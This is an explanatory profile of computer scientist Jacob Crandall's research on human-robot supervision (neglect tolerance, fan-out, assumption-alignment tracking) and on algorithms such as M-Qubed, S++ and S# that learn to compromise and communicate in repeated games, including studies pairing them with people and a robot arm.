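# Jacob Crandall on building machines that cooperate with people

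## Crandall's career, his early robot research and the games he uses to study cooperation

Jacob W. Crandall is a computer scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah. He designs algorithms that cooperate with a person or another machine over many encounters when the two sides want partly different things. The best-known game-playing programs play chess, Go or poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a program succeeds by winning. Crandall's problem is more like that of two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge. Both can gain from an arrangement, but each would prefer one that favours their own side, and each may be tempted to break it. A machine in that position has to reach a compromise and keep to it without being exploited by a partner that does not. Crandall's algorithms for doing this include M-Qubed, S++ and S#, and S# also exchanges short messages with its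 partner.

He came to the subject while working on a more practical question about robots, namely how much of a person's attention they use up.

### Career

Crandall's curriculum vitae lists three computer science degrees from Brigham Young University (BYU): a bachelor's in 2001, a master's in 2004 and a doctorate in 2006. His adviser was Michael Goodrich, who works on human-robot interaction and decision theory and was still publishing with him in 2024. From January 2006 to June 2008 Crandall was a postdoctoral associate in Mary Cummings's Humans and Automation Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then spent eight years at the Masdar Institute of Science and Technology in Abu Dhabi, which his BYU profile describes as a new graduate research university formed in collaboration with MIT. He returned to BYU in August 2016 as an associate professor and has been a full professor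 since September 2021.

Crandall's two lines of research overlapped from the start. He wrote his master's thesis on human-robot systems and his doctoral dissertation on learning in repeated games, and he published a major paper on each topic in the summer of 2005.

### How much attention a robot needs

A robot that can work alone for a while leaves its operator free to do something else, such as run a second robot. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) wanted to calculate how much one person can manage at once. Their central idea is neglect tolerance, which is roughly how long a robot keeps working acceptably without human attention. They formally define it as a pair of quantities. Neglect time is the expected time an operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction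 time is the expected time the operator must spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. The definition includes both because a robot that runs alone for a minute is of little help if the operator then needs ten minutes to restore its performance.

For identical robots doing independent tasks, the two numbers give the largest team one person can manage, a figure the authors call fan-out:

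fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

If each robot runs acceptably for 60 seconds on its own (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention (its interaction time), one operator can manage four robots, because there is time to attend to three others while the first runs alone. With a fifth robot, the operator would be away from the first for 80 seconds, and its performance would be below the acceptable threshold for the last 20. Better autonomy that extends neglect time to 100 seconds allows six robots, and a better interface that cuts interaction time to 10 seconds allows seven.

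When the robots differ, a team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve all the others. If three robots each need 20 seconds of interaction and have neglect times of 60, 60 and 30 seconds, the third has to wait 40 seconds while the operator serves the other two. That is longer than its neglect time, so the team is not feasible, even though the average neglect time is 50 seconds.

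Both quantities depend on the threshold. A designer who requires high performance gets a short neglect time and therefore a small team. A robot's performance may also keep falling while the returning operator works out what state the robot is in, so the operator has to turn back to it before its performance reaches the threshold.

Crandall and his co-authors recruited 40 computer science and engineering undergraduates who had never driven the robots, and had them guide simulated ones through mazes using one of three control schemes. In teleoperation, the student steered with a joystick. In the point-to-point scheme, the student told the robot what to do at the next intersection, and in the scripted scheme, the student set a series of waypoints for it to follow. Students could work with a robot for as long as they liked, but once they left it, the software locked them out for a set period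 and gave them a second robot or two-digit sums to work on. The researchers scored performance at each moment as the robot's progress toward its goal divided by the progress it would have made at top speed along the shortest path.

In mazes of moderate complexity, a scripted robot was still working at about 40 per cent of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two schemes had fallen to or near zero. Teleoperated robots reached their peak soonest once a student took control, but they needed almost constant attention to maintain even a modest average. Crandall and his co-authors caution that such figures hold only for operators with similar skills. Results also vary with conditions. When eight experienced users drove a real robot through a condemned building, the point-to-point scheme reached higher peaks than the scripted one, largely because the robot's estimate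 of its own position was imprecise and waypoints landed in the wrong places.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether measurements from people who were not running a full team could predict how a team would do. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, predicted how long various three-robot teams would take to collect nine goals, and then had 24 other people run those teams. Predicted and observed times mostly agreed, with 9 to 15 runs per comparison, and the model ranked the team designs almost correctly. But in complex mazes, when most of the robots used the simpler point-to-point scheme, people finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the overloaded operators had placed robots in different regions and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The formula did not account for this strategy because it assumes the robots are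 independent.

Crandall continued this work at MIT. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, he and Cummings looked for a set of measures that designers could use to decide how many robots to put in a team, how much autonomy to give them and when to change it.

More recently, Crandall has worked on robots that estimate for themselves how well they will do. The 2005 study had tried to measure the complexity of the robot's surroundings. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, a paper Crandall co-wrote, regard the effect of complexity on performance as an unsolved problem and use a method that doesn't depend on solving it. In this method, called assumption-alignment tracking, designers list the assumptions the robot's software makes, for instance that the camera image has little noise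 or that the robot moves straight when told to. They write a checker for each assumption, and the robot predicts its chances of success by comparing the current pattern of violations with similar moments in past runs. In tests on two mazes that were not in the training data, the predictions separated success from failure early in the task. The method took a good deal of programming, with more than 2,700 lines of code to assess the robot compared with about 1,100 to run it.

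*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results with a real robot arm that arranged blocks on a table. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) added a check on whether the first prediction is right. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) used the method to explain a robot's behaviour.

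### Partners with partly conflicting interests

In all of this work, the operator and the robot share the same goals. In Crandall's second line of research, each player has its own payoffs. His dissertation, *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall, 2005), distinguishes games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, games in which the players' interests coincide and they need only coordinate, and the large class in between, where their interests partly conflict. He studies this middle class mainly through repeated games, in which the same players choose actions and receive payoffs each round without knowing when play will end. The other player, human or machine, is called the partner (or "associate" in some of his papers).

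In his dissertation, Crandall gives the learning machine the selfish goal of earning the highest average payoff it can over time. The machine cooperates only as a means to that end. Crandall judges a learner by the quality of the strategy it settles on, how fast it gets there and the range of partners it can deal with. He notes that these criteria conflict, since a learner may have to go slowly to be sure of learning correctly.

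The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table below, the machine's payoff comes first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Machine defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The dissertation uses payoffs of −1, 0, 1 and 2, which rank the outcomes in the same order.)

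The maximin value, which the dissertation calls the minimax value, is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. The machine can get as little as 0 if it cooperates, but it gets at least 1 if it defects. Mixing the two does not help, because against a partner that always defects, each round of cooperation earns 0 instead of 1. The maximin value is therefore 1 for the machine and, by symmetry, for its partner. A player has no reason to accept a lower average payoff.

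The other number describes a good agreement, the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over their maximin values. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a gain of 2 over the maximin value, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. If the players take turns exploiting each other, each averages 2.5 and the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In a lopsided deal, the partner might cooperate in every round while the machine defects in every second one, so that the machine averages 4 and the partner 1.5. The partner still does better than its maximin value, but the product falls to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. No other mixture of outcomes beats 4, so the Nash bargaining solution is 3 each. Crandall's 2018 paper on cooperation between people and machines counts this solution as mutual cooperation.

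A machine that always plays the best immediate reply will never cooperate. If its partner cooperates, defecting scores 5 instead of 3, and if its partner defects, defecting scores 1 instead of 0. Two machines that reason this way therefore score 1 each every round, which is no more than either could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its score.

Learning from experience does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose a machine estimates what each action earns and picks the better one. If its partner cooperates in a fraction *q* of the rounds, defection earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* on average and cooperation earns 3*q*, so defection earns 1 + *q* more, whatever *q* is. The mistake is to treat *q* as fixed when it depends on what the machine does. Crandall criticizes traditional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions,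 for producing short-sighted strategies of this kind in repeated games.

Cooperating can earn a machine more than defecting when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner cooperates until the machine first defects, then defects in every later round. A machine that defects from the beginning earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while a machine that cooperates earns 3 every round. Both have 6 after two rounds, but after ten the defector has 14 and the cooperator has 30. If the game continues after each round with probability *p*, the cooperator's expected total is 3/(1 − *p*) and the defector's is 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperating earns at least as much on average when *p* is at least one half. But a machine that cooperates unconditionally would earn 0 against a partner that always defects.

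Game theory leaves many outcomes possible. According to the folk theorem, if players think the game very likely to continue, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them at least its maximin value can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation, the lopsided deal and mutual defection all qualify. Because many games have more than one equilibrium, Crandall concludes that a learner must do more than find a best reply. It must also influence its partner so that the best reply available to it is profitable. He also has reservations about game theory's assumption that players are rational, since real partners often are not.

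### Stated aims

In BYU News' *Let’s make a deal*, a 2018 release about S#, Crandall said the end goal was to understand "the mathematics behind cooperation with people" and the attributes a machine needs to develop social skills. He added that AI must be able to respond to people and articulate what it is doing. In TUN's *Trash-Talking AI Could Help Humans Get Along with Each Other*, he said his group had worked on the subject for many years because AI research had paid less attention to repeated encounters that call for real compromise. "Machines need to do more than compete," he told the journalist Snow (2017) in *Computers learn to cooperate better than humans*, and suggested robotics, which puts more emphasis on cooperation, as a model for the rest of AI.

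He also hopes that such machines will help people get along with each other. He told BYU News that friendships break down, and that machines, which are often better than people at reaching compromises, might teach people how to do it. The study behind the release compared pairs of people, pairs of machines and mixed pairs, but did not test whether people would carry such a lesson into their dealings with one another. He told TUN that his next steps included finding out whether a robot does better with "tough love" or with politeness and empathy, and combining the work with business, psychology, sociology and medicine.

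Crandall appears to have taken no public position on AI risk or AI regulation. The closest he comes is a view, paraphrased by TUN, that people should understand how AI is developed and the limits of what it should do for them.

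## Designing a strategy that compromises without being exploited

Crandall and Michael Goodrich's first attempt at such a strategy was M-Qubed, a learning algorithm that risks cooperating but limits how much it can lose. It worked, but it took thousands of rounds to learn. Crandall's later algorithm, S++, also limits its losses but starts from a set of ready-made strategies, so it can reach a compromise much sooner.

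### M-Qubed

Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, asked two things of a learner. It should never settle on a strategy that earns less than its maximin value, and it should make and accept compromises that pay. None of the eight existing learning methods they reviewed did both across all types of game. Their revised version, Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, split the second requirement in two, which gave three goals:

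- Security: average payoffs in the long run are at least the maximin value, whatever the partner does.
- Coordination: when the players' interests coincide, the machine finds the outcome that is best for both.
- Cooperation: when their interests partly conflict, the machine earns about as much as the Nash bargaining solution would give it, or more.

M-Qubed observes its own payoffs and its partner's actions, but not its partner's payoffs. It therefore cannot determine at the start whether the game is a contest, a coordination problem or something in between.

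M-Qubed keeps a table of estimated future rewards, with one entry for each combination of the previous round's outcome and the action it could take next. In these estimates, each later round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. Because the estimates depend on what happened in the previous round, M-Qubed can learn that defecting now leads to a round in which its partner defects too. Three biases then affect how it uses the table.

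The best-response bias makes M-Qubed pick the action with the highest estimate, unless the maximin strategy guarantees at least as much. The optimistic bias initially sets every estimate to the highest possible value, which is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20, when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. An action's estimate falls only when M-Qubed tries it and earns less, so a few early losses don't make a risky but profitable action look worthless.

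The cautious bias limits the cost of this optimism. M-Qubed keeps track of its accumulated loss, which is how far its total payoff has fallen short of the maximin value for every round played. In each round it follows a cautious rule with probability

(accumulated loss ÷ tolerated loss)^10

This probability is about 0.001 when the loss is half of what the designer tolerates, 0.11 at 80 per cent, 0.35 at 90 per cent and 1 at the limit. Once it reaches 1, it stays there for the rest of the game. Crandall and Goodrich call the tenth power a heuristic that leaves time for cooperation to develop. Their cautious rule imposes the maximin strategy only once the loss reaches the limit, so the security guarantee comes from the limit, not the exponent.

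To prove that guarantee, let *L* be the tolerated loss and *v* the maximin value. M-Qubed's accumulated loss either stays below *L* forever or reaches it in some round. In that round the loss can exceed *L* by at most *v*, because no payoff is below 0. From then on M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy, so its expected further loss is zero or less. In both cases the expected average payoff after *t* rounds is at least *v* − (*L* + *v*)/*t*, which approaches *v* as *t* grows.

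Crandall and Goodrich entered M-Qubed in tournaments against 16 other learning algorithms in twelve games. Each pair played 300,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each tournament 50 times. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616 a round, ahead of 0.600 for the runner-up. In a second type of tournament, successful algorithms multiplied from one generation to the next, and M-Qubed ended with 34.2 per cent of the population on average, the largest share. It did badly in games that reward stubbornness. In the Battle of the Sexes, where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, it came tenth, behind algorithms that kept playing the action that could give them their highest payoff. In randomly generated games of pure competition, it lost small amounts to the stronger algorithms and had almost died out after 1,000 generations.

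Optimism mattered most: when Crandall and Goodrich removed it, M-Qubed's average share of the population fell to nearly zero in games that called for coordination or compromise. Removing the maximin strategy halved its share in competitive games, a smaller effect than they expected, since few of the other learners could exploit the gap. An opponent that knew M-Qubed's strategy in full could exploit it. Against such an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, the complete M-Qubed took about 3,500 rounds to bring its average payoff up to the maximin value.

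With the 2011 paper's settings, the tolerated loss in a game with two actions is between 200 and 400 points. In a prisoner's dilemma with a maximin value of 0.2, a machine that kept cooperating with a defector would lose 0.2 points a round, so it would take at least 1,000 rounds to reach the limit, which is far too slow for a human partner. Crandall later cited the paper as an example of learning that takes thousands of interactions even in simple games.

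### Regret and disappointment

An expert algorithm starts with a set of ready-made strategies or learning rules, called experts, and can learn faster because it only has to find out which of them to follow. Researchers usually judge such algorithms by regret, which is how much more the best expert would have earned if the partner's actions had stayed the same. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) argued that regret is the wrong measure when the partner reacts. He proposed disappointment instead, which is how much more the best expert would have earned given how the partner would have reacted to it.

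His example is a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma divided by five, so mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each and mutual defection 0.2. The machine has two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Over 20 rounds, the averages per round are:

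| | Payoff | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

The defector earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 19, which averages 0.24. It has no regret, because once tit-for-tat started defecting, cooperating against those same moves would have earned less. The cooperator has a regret of 0.40, because defecting against 20 straight rounds of cooperation would have earned 1 per round. But tit-for-tat would never have cooperated with a defector for 20 rounds. Disappointment accounts for how the partner would have responded, and it always ranks algorithms facing the same partner in the order of their payoffs.

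After the journal accepted the paper, Crandall learned that other researchers had defined nearly the same quantity as disappointment under the name "policy regret". He added a footnote saying that his version also covers experts that learn during play, an extension he called "somewhat trivial". A machine can compute its regret as it plays, but to compute its disappointment it would need to know how an unfamiliar partner would have reacted to moves it never made. Researchers can therefore use disappointment to evaluate an algorithm, but the algorithm itself needs some other guide.

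No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown partner. In his proof, Crandall imagines a partner that cooperates for 100 rounds and then checks the machine's moves against a secret sequence. If all 100 match, the partner cooperates forever. Otherwise it defects forever. An expert that happened to play the sequence and then defected would average close to 1 in a long game. With two actions there are 2^100 possible sequences, so a machine that doesn't know the right one will almost certainly miss it. It can then guarantee itself only 0.2. The example is contrived, but real partners can also hold a first impression for a long time.

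Crandall therefore aimed for low disappointment against the algorithms a machine is likely to meet. He tested four existing expert algorithms in ten games against twelve partners, some fixed and some learning. None of the four quickly reached low disappointment against every kind of partner. Exp3, a popular algorithm with proven limits on its regret, did worst. Crandall traced the problem to how these algorithms explore. They try one expert after another, and a partner facing such erratic play has little chance of working out what the machine is offering.

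His remedy was a meta-algorithm, a filter that lets the expert algorithm choose only among experts that could still earn as much as it currently expects. With the filter, all four algorithms had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds. But against Bully, a strategy that insists on the best deal for itself, one algorithm did worse with the filter for the first 100 rounds, because the filter held back the experts that did best against Bully when they looked unpromising.

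These results are experimental, and Crandall left a theoretical treatment for later. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) provides theory for a closely related measure called repeated policy regret. The paper uses the same prisoner's dilemma. If both players minimize ordinary regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, where they earn 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their average repeated policy regret goes to zero.

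Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve this in general without certain conditions. The strategy used as the standard of comparison must not change too quickly, and both that strategy and the opponents must have imperfect memories. In their model of imperfect memory, the influence of past rounds fades exponentially. Crandall's partner with the secret sequence violates that condition because its first 100 rounds determine everything it does afterwards, so the theory does not cover this hard case. The theory also does not guarantee quick learning, since the bound for one of the proposed algorithms grows exponentially with the number of past rounds it takes into account.

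### How S++ works

S++ combines Crandall's filter with S, an older algorithm that keeps using an expert as long as the payoffs are good enough. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes the version the team later used with people. Unlike M-Qubed, this version starts with a description of the whole game, including the partner's payoffs.

S++ begins by computing possible compromises. For a weight *w* between 0 and 1, it finds the joint plan that maximizes *w* times its own payoff plus (1 − *w*) times its partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, a weight of 0.5 gives mutual cooperation at 3 each. A weight of 0.9 gives 5 to the machine and 0 to the partner, and a weight of 0.1 does the reverse. S++ also considers plans that alternate between two of these outcomes, such as one that averages 4 for the machine and 1.5 for the partner. It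 leaves out longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to recognize.

S++ selects five of these compromises. One is the most equal, which in this game gives each player 3. Two others each favor a different player, giving that player as much as possible while leaving the other at least its maximin value. In this game, the favored player gets 4 and the other gets 1.5. S++ picks the remaining two to make the set as varied as possible.

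Each compromise becomes two experts, a leader and a follower. The leader is a trigger strategy that offers the compromise and punishes a partner that gains by departing from it. Suppose the offer is 3 each and the partner defects once, earning 5. The leader then defects until the partner's total since the defection is lower than it would have been under the deal. After one round of punishment the partner has at most 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation, so the leader punishes once more. The partner then has at most 7 instead of 9, and the leader returns to its offer. The follower plays the same compromise but never punishes, which suits a partner that is already leading. The other three of the 13 experts are the maximin strategy, a preventative strategy, and a learner that models the partner and looks for the best reply.

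S++ then chooses among the experts in a repeating cycle:

1. It computes each expert's potential, the highest payoff it can expect from that expert. In the 2014 version, a leader's potential is what it would earn if the partner made its best reply.
2. It drops every expert whose potential is below the aspiration level, the average payoff per round that S++ currently expects to be able to reach. In the 2014 version, this level starts at the highest potential in the set.
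3. It selects one of the remaining experts. If the last one earned at least the aspiration level, S++ keeps it. If not, S++ is likely to pick another at random, and the chance rises with the shortfall.
4. It follows the selected expert for *m* rounds and records the average payoff *R*.
5. It updates the aspiration level α by the rule α ← λ^m α + (1 − λ^m)R, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level moves.

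As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the aspiration level is 3.5 in the game above. The leader that offers the machine 4 qualifies, but the one that offers 3 each does not. The partner rejects the lopsided deal, and the machine averages only 1 over the next five rounds. With λ = 0.95, λ^5 is about 0.774, so the new level is

0.774 × 3.5 + 0.226 × 1 ≈ 2.93

The fair compromise, worth 3, now qualifies. If S++ selects it and the partner accepts, the aspiration level rises toward the payoff of 3 but never passes it, so S++ stays with the deal. If the partner rejects every offer, the level keeps falling until the maximin strategy qualifies too. The 2014 version also has a safeguard taken from M-Qubed. It switches permanently to the maximin strategy if total payoffs fall more than 100 points behind the maximin value. The value of λ determines how long S++ holds out for a better deal.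 At the 0.99 that Crandall used in 2014, the level would take 23 of the same bad rounds to fall from 3.5 to below 3.

S++ plays for its own payoff. In Chicken, where each player gains by standing firm if the other gives way, S++ first tries to bully a copy of itself and turns to fair experts only when that fails. When its partner is Bully, it learns to give way because that is its best response.

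### The comparison of 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. The games covered all 144 structures possible when two players each have two actions and strictly rank the four outcomes. Each game lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in an evolving population. The table shows some of the results, with 1 as the best rank.

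| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) | Mean rank on all measures |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 |
| Manipulator | 3 / 2 / 3 | 3.7 |
| Bully | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.8 |
| S | 5 / 5 / 8 | 6.4 |
| M-Qubed | 14 / 20 / 4 | 13.2 |
| Generalized tit-for-tat | 11 / 14 / 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 | 19 / 23 / 11 | 17.2 |

S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings (six measures at each of three game lengths) and second in the other three. The gap between S and S++ fits Crandall's argument for dropping unpromising experts early. Generalized tit-for-tat, which has a strong record in the prisoner's dilemma, slipped down the rankings as games grew longer because it does not adapt to its partner. Exp3 and other algorithms that minimize regret also did poorly.

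M-Qubed's ranking depended on the contest. It won in 2011, when it had 300,000 rounds to learn in and faced rivals that did not need to know their partners' payoffs. In the 2018 comparison, it still ranked fourth by average payoff after 50,000 rounds, but in short games it was well behind algorithms that could compute a deal before play began. S++ can also compute a deal in advance, but it doesn't need perfect information to do well. In Crandall's 2014 tests, its payoffs fell only slightly when it misjudged its partner's payoffs, while those of Bully and Manipulator fell substantially. The partners in the 2018 comparison were all algorithms, and people proved harder to cooperate with.

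Much other research concentrates on predicting the partner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of this work, describes programs that model other agents' behaviour, goals and beliefs, often by learning from those agents' past actions, and use the models to make decisions. S++ has one expert of this kind, but its leaders try to change what the partner does. In *When Autonomous Agents Model Other Agents*, a 2020 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Crandall appealed for such agents to have "mouths" and "ears" as well. S++ could neither speak nor listen, so a partner could learn what it was offering only by watching its moves.

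## Adding talk to the strategy and testing it on people

Crandall and his colleagues first tested S++ on people before giving it any way to talk. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, play four games of at least 50 rounds each. The participants faced another person, S++, an older learning algorithm and a program resembling tit-for-tat, without knowing which was which. S++ earned about as much playing with people as people earned playing with each other, and the paper concluded that machines were catching up in social games.

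In 2018, Crandall and colleagues reported a study of the same design and counted how often both players cooperated. S++ and its human partners reached the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did about as badly, so human performance was a low bar. Two copies of S++ usually reached a deal.

Crandall's team suspected that people needed to talk. Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more when they can exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the players or directly change their payoffs. The team therefore built S#, a version of S++ that can send and respond to such messages. S# and S++ are identical in games without messages.

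### How S# speaks and listens

Each of S++'s experts follows a plan that a person could state in a sentence, such as "split the gains equally and punish cheating". Most other learning programs could communicate little about their strategies, which consist of numbers that do not translate into plain language.

At the start of a round, S# and its partner each choose messages from a fixed list. Neither sees the other's messages until it has sent its own, and then both choose their actions. Each of S#'s experts has a state machine for picking messages, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. An event in the game moves the expert to a new state and triggers a set phrase. The events are general, such as the partner keeping to the deal, breaking it or gaining by breaking it, so the same phrases work in any game. Only proposals have to name particular moves, except in repeated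 stochastic games, where each round is a sequence of moves. In those games S# makes general proposals ("Let's cooperate") and leaves the partner to work out the details.

The table shows how one trigger strategy plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The partner defects once, in round 2.

| Round | Message from S# before the round | S# plays | Partner plays | Partner's payoff |
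|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes mutual cooperation and threatens to punish a breach | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| 2 | Praises the partner | Cooperate | Defect | 5 |
| 3 | Complains and announces a punishment | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| 4 | Gloats over the partner's lower payoff | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| 5 | Forgives the partner and renews the offer | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |

S++ would have made the same moves without sending messages, leaving the partner to guess whether rounds 3 and 4 were a punishment or the end of cooperation. If a partner breaks the deal without gaining from it, S# complains but does not punish.

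S# also uses its partner's proposals to narrow its choice of experts, considering only those that both meet its aspiration level and fit the partner's latest proposal. Suppose the aspiration level is 2.9 and the partner proposes mutual cooperation, worth 3 each. Experts that aim for 4 also meet the aspiration level, but S# excludes them and follows one that plays mutual cooperation. If the aspiration level were 3.5, no expert would meet both conditions, so S# would disregard the proposal and choose as S++ does.

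A dishonest partner could take advantage of this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# listens less often to a partner that fails to carry out its own proposals. Announcing plans also makes a player easier to exploit, so S# tends to fall silent when its partner keeps ignoring its proposals. In choosing this behavior, Crandall and colleagues also had in mind the silent treatment that people use to show displeasure. In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), each of the first nine ignored proposals lowers the chance of speaking by 10 percentage points, so after five the algorithm speaks only half the time.

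### The 2018 studies

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, in which the players do best by taking turns getting the larger payoff. They played against each other and against S# on computers that hid who the partner was. In some conditions the players could send messages, and people had to choose their messages from the same list S# used.

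Without messages, neither pairs of people nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, for both kinds of pair. They mainly helped players start cooperating, as pairs that could talk reached two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner. Pairs of S# did best. They cooperated as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages, and with messages they were far more consistent.

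Many participants could not tell S# from a person. S# and human partners did not differ significantly in how often participants thought they were human, or in how participants rated their intelligence, the clarity of their intentions and the usefulness of their messages. The shared list of phrases probably helped, since a program is easier to mistake for a person when people have to use its vocabulary. But S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

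Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap between pairs of people and pairs of S# to loyalty and honesty. After cooperating with a partner for a couple of rounds, S# rarely stopped. Many people did, and almost all of them earned less as a result. A sizable share of people also broke promises made in their messages. S# usually does what it proposes because its proposals come from the plan it is about to follow.

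The researchers then estimated that if everyone had been loyal and honest in these two respects, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. This makes the strong assumption that people would otherwise have played exactly as they did, although people who could rely on their partners might have behaved differently in later rounds. The estimate is therefore better evidence of where cooperation broke down than of how much training people in these habits would help.

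Oudah and colleagues tested what S# should say by giving it and a more lenient algorithm several styles of speech and pairing them with 96 people. Polite and purely factual versions of S# best balanced earning well with being liked, while silent versions influenced their partners less than rude ones did. In a second study, with 48 people, a polite S# that could neither propose nor understand plans did no better than a silent one, which suggests that talking about plans mattered more than being polite.

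Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five games across all their studies. Each game had two players, who both knew all the payoffs. The players who could talk to S# used set phrases.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) removed the limit on phrases. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. People cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds without communication and in 84 per cent when they could chat freely before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. They consider their results consistent with Crandall's finding that the ability to communicate brings cooperation with machines up to human levels.

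However, GPT-5.2 was a much easier partner than S#. It opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so there was little left to negotiate after the first chat. S# often begins by asking for more than an equal share. The 2026 experiment suggests that talk helps in general, but it does not show how S# would do if people could speak to it freely.

### The Block Dilemma

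Talk had made S# a good partner, but without it S# still cooperated far more with copies of itself than with people. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, including Crandall, looked for the reason using a game with several kinds of compromise.

In this game, the Block Dilemma, two players take turns picking from nine blocks of different shapes, colours and values until each has three. A set is valid if its blocks all share a colour, all share a shape or have nothing in common. A valid set earns the sum of its values, and an invalid one loses a quarter of that sum. The squares are worth the most. In a version scored in points that Crandall and colleagues had used earlier, the main outcomes were:

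- A safe compromise: both players collect sets of middling value and earn 18 points each.
- Domination: one player takes the squares and earns 40, while the other earns 10.
- Taking turns: the players alternate between the 40-point set and the 10-point set, so each averages 25.
- A fight: each player takes a block the other needs, and both lose points.

Taking turns yields a higher payoff than the safe compromise, but it is riskier because whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other player to do the same in the next round.

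Whiting and colleagues first observed 20 pairs of people, who played 15 rounds for real money. Ten pairs could talk freely, and ten could neither talk nor see each other's faces. The silent pairs mostly cooperated, but they settled on the safe compromise and never took turns with the squares. Many of the talking pairs did take turns, often from the first round. They earned $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for the silent pairs.

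The recorded conversations help explain the difference. Some players did not see at first that taking turns would earn them more, and their partners helped them work it out. Others used talk to bargain. In one pair, the second player in effect used a trigger strategy with a spoken warning. The first player had taken the squares three rounds running, reasoning that whoever picks first could always get away with it. The second player wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation might work, then tried it, and neither got a valid set that round. In the next round the first player gave up the squares, and the two alternated for the rest of the game.

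Pairs of bots running S#, by contrast, often learned to take turns even without messages, and they almost never chose the safe compromise. They were slower than people to settle, and one bot was more likely to dominate the other. Once settled, they often had a better deal than silent pairs of people ever found.

### People against the robot

Whiting and colleagues then paired 45 people with Tibor, a robot arm with a screen for a face. Tibor used S# to choose its blocks. The researchers varied two kinds of signal it gave. Strategy signals were spoken proposals and statements of what it expected from its partner. Signals of "personal touch" were facial expressions, eye movements and remarks about its feelings. Participants could speak to Tibor in set phrases in every condition, even when it gave no signals.

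When Tibor gave no signals, people cooperated with it in only about a quarter of the rounds, and three of the twelve participants took turns with it for two rounds in a row. Many rounds ended in fights. The cooperation rate was more than twice as high in each of the other conditions. Even personal touch without any proposals raised the rate significantly.

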